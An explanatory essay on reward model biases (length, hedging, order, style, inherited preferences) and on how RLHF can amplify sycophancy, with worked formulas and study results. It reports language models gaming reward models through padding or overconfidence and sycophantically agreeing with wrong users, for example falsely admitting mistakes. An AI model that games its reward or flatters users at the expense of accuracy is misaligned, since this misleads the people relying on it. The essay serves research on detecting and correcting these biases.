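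The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The Qwen model gave more weight to being informative than the Llama model did, whatever the data or method, and the two did not converge with further training. This closely resembles the pattern in reward models. The one exception was that, with one of the two methods, all the models ended up with a similar balance between the speaker seeming informative and seeming kind. The choice of comparisons also affected the weights, so the base model was not the only influence.

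Murthy and colleagues also found that Qwen generally gave less weight to kindness than Llama did, but in the one-word tests the Qwen-based reward model favoured communion more than the Llama-based one. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used models of different sizes and measured different things, but a high score for the word "friendship" evidently doesn't guarantee a kind reply about the cake.

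Leaderboard rank is also weak evidence about a reward model's values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that benchmark rank did not predict how strongly reward models favoured gender and occupational stereotypes. The audit did not examine whether those preferences came from the base models.

### Is the base model a prior?

When developers train a language model against a reward, the starting model plays the part of a prior. The base model can therefore influence the final language model twice, once as its starting point and once through the reward model. Suppose that both come from the same base model and that the reward model has inherited part of its preferences, so that r(y) = r*(y) + c log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and r* is the reward without the inherited part. Then

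π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(r*(y)/β)

If the base model prefers "love" to "freedom" by three to one and c equals β, the inherited preference becomes nine to one. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model would reduce the exponent toward 1 but never below it.

The term "prior" is not literally accurate for the reward model. Standard training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of comparisons and never calculates a posterior. The part of the network that outputs the score usually starts with random weights, so at first the model should have no consistent preference for love or freedom. The network calculates the score from features supplied by the base model.

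A simplified reward model shows how features alone can produce a bias. Let φ(y) be a list of numbers that the base model uses to represent answer y, and let the score be a weighted sum of them, r(y) = u · φ(y). When raters prefer A to B, one training step changes the weights by

Δu = ε × (1 − P(A preferred to B)) × (φ(A) − φ(B))

where ε is the learning rate. The weights thus come to favour whatever features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Suppose that helpful answers usually win and that training produces a weight of 1 on a feature associated with helpfulness. If "love" has a value of 0.8 on that feature in Gemma and "freedom" 0.5, the Gemma-based model will score "love" higher. With the values reversed, the Llama-based model will score "freedom" higher, although no comparison mentioned either word.

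This has a Bayesian counterpart in which each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s². Before any evidence arrives, the expected score of every answer is zero, and the covariance between the scores of A and B is s² φ(A) · φ(B). On this account, the base model supplies assumptions about which answers are alike rather than an initial preference for love. That preference appears once the model has learned something about similar answers. The correspondence is only approximate because real training also changes the features.

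One experiment that could show how far the comparison with a prior holds is to save the reward model much earlier in training. The first saved copy in the Skywork runs came after 1,000 steps, or 16,000 comparisons, so the gap might have appeared only during those steps. If the base model contributes only assumptions about similarity, there should be no consistent gap at the start of training, and one should then appear quickly before it narrows.

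Another test is to fix the number of training steps and vary the number of distinct comparisons. A Bayesian observer would learn only from the distinct ones, whereas gradient training can keep changing the scores when it repeats old ones. Researchers could also train one reward model from the original Gemma and another from the copy that prefers authority words. If the base model acts as a prior, the reward model trained from the copy should overvalue authority words at first, and relevant comparisons should reduce the difference between the two reward models much faster than irrelevant ones.

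None of these experiments would show where the base model's preferences came from. Frequency is one candidate, since people's perceptual expectations can shift toward whatever they see most often. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found that most reward models gave higher scores to common English words. For questions about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten models even after controlling for how positive the words were. The researchers suspect that word frequencies from pretraining affect the scores. But changing the frequency of slow motion did not remove the bias in MotionNet, the small network that underestimated the speed of faint patterns. Testing whether Gemma favours "love" because the word is so common in its training text would require pretraining a model on text in which it is rarer.

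## Reward models, answer length and expressed confidence

Longer answers are often better because they tend to cover more of the question and show more of the working, so a reward model trained on people's choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) documented this early. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes it as a tendency to give longer answers higher scores whether or not they are more helpful, and adds that language models trained on such scores often become needlessly wordy.

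Using length as a cue to quality can be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to assume that light comes from above. Whether it misleads depends on how much other evidence is available and whether length still correlates with quality in the answers being judged.

### A weak cue in clear and close comparisons

Cues are easiest to combine as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even chance. If two cues are independent given which answer is better, and both answers are equally likely to be better before we see the cues, we can apply Bayes' rule by adding the log-odds that each cue gives on its own.

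Suppose that the longer of two answers wins 60 per cent of the time. Length then adds log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, to the longer answer's log-odds. If everything else gives answer A log-odds of 2 against answer B, A has an 88 per cent chance of being better without counting length. Length changes this only slightly, to 92 per cent if A is longer and 83 per cent if it is shorter. But if everything else gives A log-odds of only 0.1, its chance without counting length is 52 per cent. Length then raises it to 62 per cent if A is longer or lowers it to 42 per cent if A is shorter, so even a weak cue can change which answer is favoured.

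Bradley–Terry scores are on the same scale, so a reward model that had learned this cue would add 0.41 to the longer answer's score. It would rank the worse answer higher whenever the better one is shorter and would otherwise lead by less than 0.41. Shinoda and colleagues give an example of two answers explaining why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, and the other is long, uses bold type and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 50.4 per cent preference for the wrong answer, so a tiny bonus for style could have decided it.

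Adding 0.41 for length is correct only if the other evidence excludes length and longer answers keep winning 60 per cent of the time. If a model's score already includes credit for thoroughness, the bonus counts the same merit twice. Longer answers may also win less often once a writer learns about the bonus and starts to pad.

To find out whether the bonus itself grows in close comparisons, we would have to estimate it separately for close and clear ones, as with presentation order. Shinoda and colleagues instead grouped comparisons by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX chose correctly 95 per cent of the time when the better answer was longer and 78 per cent when it was shorter. Subtracting one point from an answer's score for every thousand characters changed these figures to 93 and 85. Another reward model, GRM, had almost no gap before the penalty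 (90 and 89 per cent), and the penalty created one in the opposite direction (88 and 91). FsfairX therefore seems to reward length, and a fixed penalty can easily overcorrect a model that doesn't. These results don't show whether the bonus grows in close comparisons, because a comparison in which the shorter answer is better isn't necessarily close.

### Short, long and wrong answers to school mathematics

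Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers whose correctness they could check. They had a small language model attempt each problem in a school mathematics collection 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct attempts to an average of 477 words without changing their answers. An unbiased reward model should score the correct attempt above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version, though it may still prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

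The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer higher. The last two columns show the results after Fein and colleagues corrected the models using the method explained below.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Short, after correction | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
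| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, which dates from 2023, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. It did much better when the correct answer was long, presumably because of the length rather than the mathematics. The log-odds example would lead us to expect this of a model with almost no other evidence. However, DeBERTa also differs from the other four models in architecture and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

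The four newer models made the opposite error. The accuracy of AllenAI-Llama fell by 25 percentage points when the correct answer was long. Its developers, like those of the Skywork models, had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can produce a bias toward short answers. Overcorrection by the developers is a more likely cause than efficient coding, although the result resembles the repulsion in the size-weight illusion. Training the same model with and without the selected data would show whether the selection caused the bias.

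On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, however, all four models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer answers may have been better, or questions that call for long answers may also get high scores. Some of the penalty for length in mathematics may be deserved, since instructions to pad a solution can lead to irrelevant material and mistakes, but scoring a padded correct solution below a wrong one is harder to defend.

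### The cost of a hedge

Fein and colleagues tested expressed confidence by introducing the same answers with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The fall ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

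A reader who can't check an answer has reason to penalise hedges, because people who say they are unsure are probably wrong more often. But a reader who can see that an answer is wrong should prefer the hedged version, because it is less misleading. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

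The models mostly preferred direct answers to hedged ones, whether or not the answers were right. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.7 per cent of the questions it otherwise judged correctly and 98.6 per cent of those it got wrong. After the correction, these figures were 65 and 34 per cent. The model's scores evidently contained some information about its reliability, which its general preference for directness had hidden.

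### Order and style

The order of options within a question can affect a reward model's score, even though the model scores one answer at a time and so can't favour whichever of two answers comes first, as some language-model graders do. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option to different positions and found effects in all five models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four favoured the first over the last. When the options for a mathematics problem were listed in ordinary text, Skywork-Llama's accuracy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. On another collection of reasoning tasks, the order made no difference to its accuracy.

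Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how predictable an answer was to that model compared with the other nine, and treated the difference as a sign of that model's style. They then correlated this measure with the reward scores of 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had at least one between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. This is weaker evidence than the results on length, because the measure doesn't hold quality fixed and an answer typical of a better model may deserve a higher score. If the bias is real, a language model trained against a reward model from the same family could score well just for writing in a familiar style.

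### Removing one direction

The correction in the table works on the reward model's internal representation of an answer, which is φ(y) in the simplified reward model described earlier, where the score is r(y) = u · φ(y). To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged φ over the long correct answers, subtracted the average over the short correct ones, and scaled the result to unit length. Call this direction p. They then replaced φ(y) with

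φ′(y) = φ(y) − α (p · φ(y)) p

When α = 1, nothing remains of the representation along p. The new score is

r′(y) = r(y) − α (p · φ(y)) (u · p)

Suppose that φ has two components, one for length and one for apparent correctness, with weights of −0.5 and 1. A long correct answer with components 3 and 2 scores 0.5, while a short wrong answer with components 1 and 1.5 scores 1.0, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Without the length component, the scores are 2 and 1.5, and the correct answer ranks higher.

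This correction requires no retraining, and in the mathematics test it usually worked well. AllenAI-Llama's gap between short and long answers shrank from 25 points to about 6. DeBERTa's gap nearly vanished, but its accuracy on long answers dropped to chance, since removing a misleading cue doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. A similar correction for hedging brought every model's average penalty to within 4 points of zero. The length correction lowered the models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and the hedging correction left it unchanged.

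The method works less well when the direction also carries useful information. In another experiment, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, this would be the high label for correct answers and the low label for wrong ones. Removing the directions associated with the labels raised the correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork-Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. With α = 0.5, Skywork-Llama's correlation stayed at 0.35.

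Agreement with the user was hard to correct for a similar reason, since removing its direction weakened helpful agreement as well as harmful agreement. Fein and colleagues also argue that removing any single direction could not eliminate the bias toward particular models' styles, because that bias is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt. The correction significantly reduced order effects in only some of the models.

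Researchers have since tried more selective corrections. Shinoda and colleagues identified the neurons most closely associated with length, bold type and three other style features, and fixed their activity at its median. They changed less than 2 per cent of the neurons and avoided most of the losses that a length penalty causes, but the gains were small. When the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

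*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the weights u and leaves φ unchanged. It prepares a separate edit for each of several attributes. Given a new set of answers, it applies the edits for the attributes that most affect the scores, without using data on which answers people prefer. Combining several edits raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged across five reward models.

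At least two of those benchmarks consist of comparisons in which style and quality conflict, and gains on such comparisons can be misleading. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests, an earlier correction for length raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent where the better answer had the plainer style, but cut it from 88 to 60 per cent where the better answer was more polished. Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to select answers and to train language models, and an independent grader found less padding and less sycophancy at about the same quality. These results are more useful than benchmark scores because a correction can pass tests on existing answers and still go wrong in training.

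### A penalty that made a model overconfident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen. Several of them had worked on the method of removing directions. In the new study, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against Skywork-Llama and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each setting.

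As intended, the penalty shortened answers, from an average of 204 tokens without it to 170 at the highest setting. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, but the share of trivia questions that the model answered correctly in its own words fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 72 to 65 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean that confidence was uninformative. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

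Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to what they call reward bias substitution, in which pressure moves from one feature to another. Hedges take up words, and reward models already favour confident-sounding answers, so a model that has to be brief earns more reward by sounding sure. The run fits that account but doesn't fully establish it. Stated confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and accuracy may have fallen partly because the model wrote less before committing to an answer. Measuring accuracy when the model must hedge, or when it may work through a question without a penalty before giving a short answer, would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also used only one small language model and one reward model.

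### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers by checking whether the reward model still depends on length and still ranks better answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can always distinguish a correction that removes the bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer in the set.

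The proof is a simple example. Each answer has three features, called length, confidence and quality. People care only about quality, but the reward model adds up all three with equal weight. The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the fixed test set, so the correction looks perfect. The weight on length falls from one to zero and the other weights stay the same.

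Now train a language model against the reward, once before the correction and once after it. What happens depends on how the features go together in the answers that the language model gives before training. If those features follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, the formula for the optimal policy given earlier shifts the average of each feature by

(sum over features of correlation × weight) / β

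Removing the weight on length changes a feature's average by −ρ/β, where ρ is the feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers. For length itself, ρ = 1. The table shows four starting models, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in average confidence | Change in average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
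| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence also rises |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias relocated and quality falls |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction, the test answers and people's real preferences are the same in every row. Any score calculated from them must therefore be the same too, although the outcomes differ. (The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the other irrelevant feature, so that feature falls instead of rising. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution, which is a broad use of the word.)

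Tests based on rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, all the rankings stay the same, but training proceeds as if β had doubled. A correction can therefore change how far the policy moves from its starting point without changing any leaderboard positions.

The proof shows that these failures can happen, not that they are common. It also depends on the test answers differing from the starting model's. If the test set is a sample of the starting model's own answers and β is known, a tester can estimate what training will do by reweighting each answer by exp(r/β). But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, which are often the ones that matter most.

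### Thirty methods and a remedy

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting two whose methods Lamparth and colleagues retested. Twelve reported better results from the final policy but did not measure enough of the other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the final policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's expressed confidence. Most of the methods may work, but their published results can't rule out side effects that nobody measured.

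The new tests suggest how the failures arise. One earlier method estimates the usual relation between length and reward and subtracts it. Across open-ended prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 in magnitude. Within each prompt, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. Selection and training compare answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was the wrong measure. On the school mathematics problems, the method lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points when the reward model chose among many attempts.

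Removing a direction did better. When the five reward models chose the best of 64 attempts at each mathematics problem, their average accuracy was 62.8 per cent with the correction and 62.1 per cent without it. For open-ended prompts, the researchers estimated a new length direction from similar material, and results improved for four of the five models.

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose testing how the corrected reward affects a policy's answers. Developers would train a policy against both the original and the corrected reward model, or use each to select among many answers, and then measure the change in real quality. They would also measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with starting models from different families. If quality falls, they can try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement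 at some intermediate strength suggests that the original correction went too far, whereas a decline at every strength suggests that it removed something useful. In the idealised setting of the proof, these measurements can distinguish the four outcomes.

The remedy requires a measure of real quality that is independent of the reward model, which is available for school mathematics but not for most advice or conversation. It also covers only the features on the developers' list. To extend that list, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose which feature of the higher-scoring of two answers earned it the better score. They check each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, to see whether the first score rises and the second falls. After training, 38 to 48 per cent of the proposals passed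 both checks, depending on the models involved. But the proposals come from existing answers, and training may produce answers with features that were previously too rare to notice.

### Images designed to mislead

Vision scientists can also search for stimuli that exploit an observer's assumptions. The photograph "The Dress", which became famous in 2015, produced its effect by accident. Most viewers saw a blue and black dress, but about a third saw white and gold. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to create such effects on purpose in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*. They wrote a Bayesian model of how people interpret a scene, then had a computer adjust the scene until the model's interpretation was confidently wrong or otherwise unusual.

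Chandra and colleagues explain the idea with a thermometer. Daily high temperatures in a city average 70 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2. If it reads 100, the best estimate of the true temperature is a weighted average of the reading and the city's mean, 0.862 × 100 + 0.138 × 70, or about 95.9. For the estimate to be exactly 100, the thermometer would have to read 104.8. A picture has many quantities to adjust and no simple formula to solve, so their program calculates how each small change would affect the model's output and repeatedly makes the most useful one.

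The method produced illusions of colour, size and facial expression. In the colour experiment, people looked at computer-generated pencil erasers under an unknown light. They reported similar colours for ordinary scenes but very different ones for the designed scenes. This is a strong test of a perceptual model, because the search would probably not have found images that mislead people if the model's assumptions had differed from theirs. Images designed to fool standard neural networks usually don't fool people, except in special conditions, such as when they are shown for less than a tenth of a second.

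Training a language model against a reward model involves a similar search. Chandra and colleagues search for errors deliberately, while training selects only for high scores, but an answer can score highly because the reward model overrates it. Penalising one kind of overrated answer doesn't end the search, so further training can still produce another kind.

A preference for longer answers may be justified when a reward model is first trained, but training a policy then changes the answers that the model has to judge. Everyday scenes don't usually adapt to the viewer in this way. Suppose that padding an answer adds 0.41 to its score without improving it. When one of two existing answers is clearly better, that bonus would change the chance of either one winning by only a few percentage points. In a policy trained with β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of giving the padded version instead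 of the short one by exp(4.1), or about 60.

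## Agreement with the user, from rater bias to trained model

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented it in five AI assistants. When users suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, one assistant's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent. When users questioned Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions.

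A reward model's preference for length can start from a real link between length and quality, whereas sycophancy may start from rater bias. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly, and a policy trained to maximise that score may agree far more often than the raters' preference would suggest.

### How much raters favour agreement

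Sharma and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between pairs of answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of the pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters chose an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

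Users are often right, so raters who prefer agreement aren't necessarily making a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. They built an automated grader to measure how far each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92 per cent of test items. The figures below are percentages of comparisons. Each "difference" is the share in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

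| Collection | Chose more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chose less agreeable | Difference | Difference, valid factual claims | Difference, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and 52 per cent in the third. Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. There, the preference for agreement was strongest when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships.

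In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they share whatever misconceptions the questions contain. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy on human ratings.) The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but supports it only weakly, because the collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

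### Why more ratings don't help

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference reaches the reward model. Take a question that contains a false belief, and consider every pair made up of one answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. If P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer, their bias is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

Suppose the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern of scores. Then B equals the mean reward gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections. If raters choose agreement 55 per cent of the time in every pair, the gap is 0.2.

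Because B averages log-odds, a few decisive losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 85 per cent of the agreeing answers beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, and the other 15 per cent win only 2 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56 per cent of comparisons, but B is −0.06, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. If the raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, B and the reward gap can have opposite signs, although a large enough bias still produces a positive gap.

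Collecting more comparisons reduces the error from a mistaken prior but not the error from biased ratings. The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as a noisy but faithful report of quality, so it can't account for raters who favour an answer merely because it agrees with the user. Suppose the agreeing and correcting answers are equally good, but raters choose the agreeing one 55 per cent of the time. After 100 comparisons, the estimated gap in quality is about 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, so a true gap of zero is still plausible. After 10,000, the standard error is only 0.02, so a gap of zero seems implausible even though it is correct. If the reward model had instead started with a prior in favour of agreement and learned from unbiased raters, the same 10,000 comparisons would have removed most of the error.

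As with the listener's blocked ear, more data doesn't correct the raters' bias. More ratings only reduce the uncertainty around the reward model's wrong score. Adding raters helps only if they are right more than half the time. If five independent raters each choose the better answer 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right 41 per cent of the time.

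Adding a term for the raters' bias to the observation model would not solve the problem by itself. The choices show only the total advantage of an agreeing answer, and a total of 0.2 could come from quality, bias or both. To separate the two, developers need other evidence, such as ratings on questions with known answers or ratings from people who can check the facts. Similarly, the listener could look to see where the sound was coming from.

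People who can't check the facts may also choose a wrong answer because it is convincing. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to people who held common misconceptions, and didn't let the crowdworkers look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored them lower 45 per cent of the time.

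These figures overstate how well ordinary agreeing answers would do, because the researchers used a related reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections also gave no explanation, so the 95 per cent may partly reflect a preference for detail.

### Agreement with right and wrong users

Fein and colleagues measured agreement with the user in the five reward models they had tested for length bias. They used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion, then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model sided with the user.

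| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

An ideal model would accept 0 per cent of wrong suggestions and 100 per cent of right ones. DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama accepted wrong suggestions about equally often, but probably for different reasons. AllenAI-Llama also accepted almost all right suggestions, which suggests a strong tendency to agree. DeBERTa accepted only 60 per cent of right suggestions, even though it had chosen the same answers without them. Any suggestion seems to have disrupted its scoring, so calling its errors sycophancy would be misleading.

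The two Skywork-Qwen models went through the same training process, but the smaller one sided with wrong users almost twice as often. As with length, a weak cue probably affects a model more when it has less other evidence. Some deference may even be reasonable when a model originally favoured the right answer only narrowly. Testing this would require comparing questions whose original scores were close with questions whose original scores were far apart.

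### How training amplifies a small advantage

Suppose that agreeing answers earn 0.2 more reward than corrections and are otherwise the same. By the formula for the optimised policy, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88 per cent agreement. The raters who produced this advantage would have chosen agreement only 55 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the trained policy would agree 55 per cent of the time too. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so β = 0.1 here is β = 10 in their notation.)

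Real answers vary in score, so their general result uses averages. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its corrections. Training changes the chance of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The change is small when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 1 per cent of the time, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the rate only to about 7 per cent.

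When optimisation is weak, which means that β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (mean reward gap) / β

When optimisation is weak, the gap between the mean scores of agreeing answers and corrections determines whether training raises or lowers agreement. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the effect. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 19 out of 20 corrections score 0 and the twentieth scores 5. The mean gap favours agreement by 0.75. Starting from an even split, training at β = 5 raises agreement to 53 per cent. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, agreement falls to 25 per cent because the rare high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight. If a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well instead, stronger optimisation can raise agreement where weak optimisation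 lowered it. A small test with weak optimisation may therefore not predict what stronger training will do.

Best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, follows a similar rule. As N grows, the result depends more on which kind of answer is more common among the very highest-scoring answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on two collections of general knowledge questions and one of algebra word problems, with users who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then ran best-of-N selection with a different language model. As N increased, agreement became more common on the questions where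 agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

Predicting the direction from another model's answers is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain. Separate instructions produced the agreeing answers and the corrections, so the reward models may have been responding to differences in length or tone. The reward gap also favoured correction on most questions.

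Whether training increases sycophancy overall therefore depends on the questions and the starting model, which may explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had found for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model gave increasingly biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training for best-of-N selection with another language model, the selected answers repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

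### Subtracting a penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This divides m₁ by exp(λ/β), so the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from increasing is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already no greater than m₀. In the first example, m₁/m₀ is exp(2) and β is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2 and exactly cancels the advantage. They proved that, among all the policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the uncorrected policy.

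The guarantee is limited. If the starting model agrees with a false belief half the time, the corrected policy will too. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement even when an answer only implies it. If the detector misses subtle agreement, training may simply make agreement subtler, much as a length penalty pushed one model toward overconfidence.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

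### When written principles and fitted weights disagree

Another approach is to make the reward explicit enough for developers to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, into a rubric of 329 criteria and uses 89 of them in its experiments. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria.

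To score sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated a new response and checked whether the original response was closer to what the user wanted to hear. To find the weights, they gave a language model the whole constitution and had it rank candidate responses. They used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to choose the weights that best predicted these rankings.

Gemma 3 12B was given the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy in its rankings was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. AI raters can evidently have the same kind of bias as human raters, although with 89 partly overlapping criteria and 800 rankings, a single weight may also reflect something else that accompanies sycophancy.

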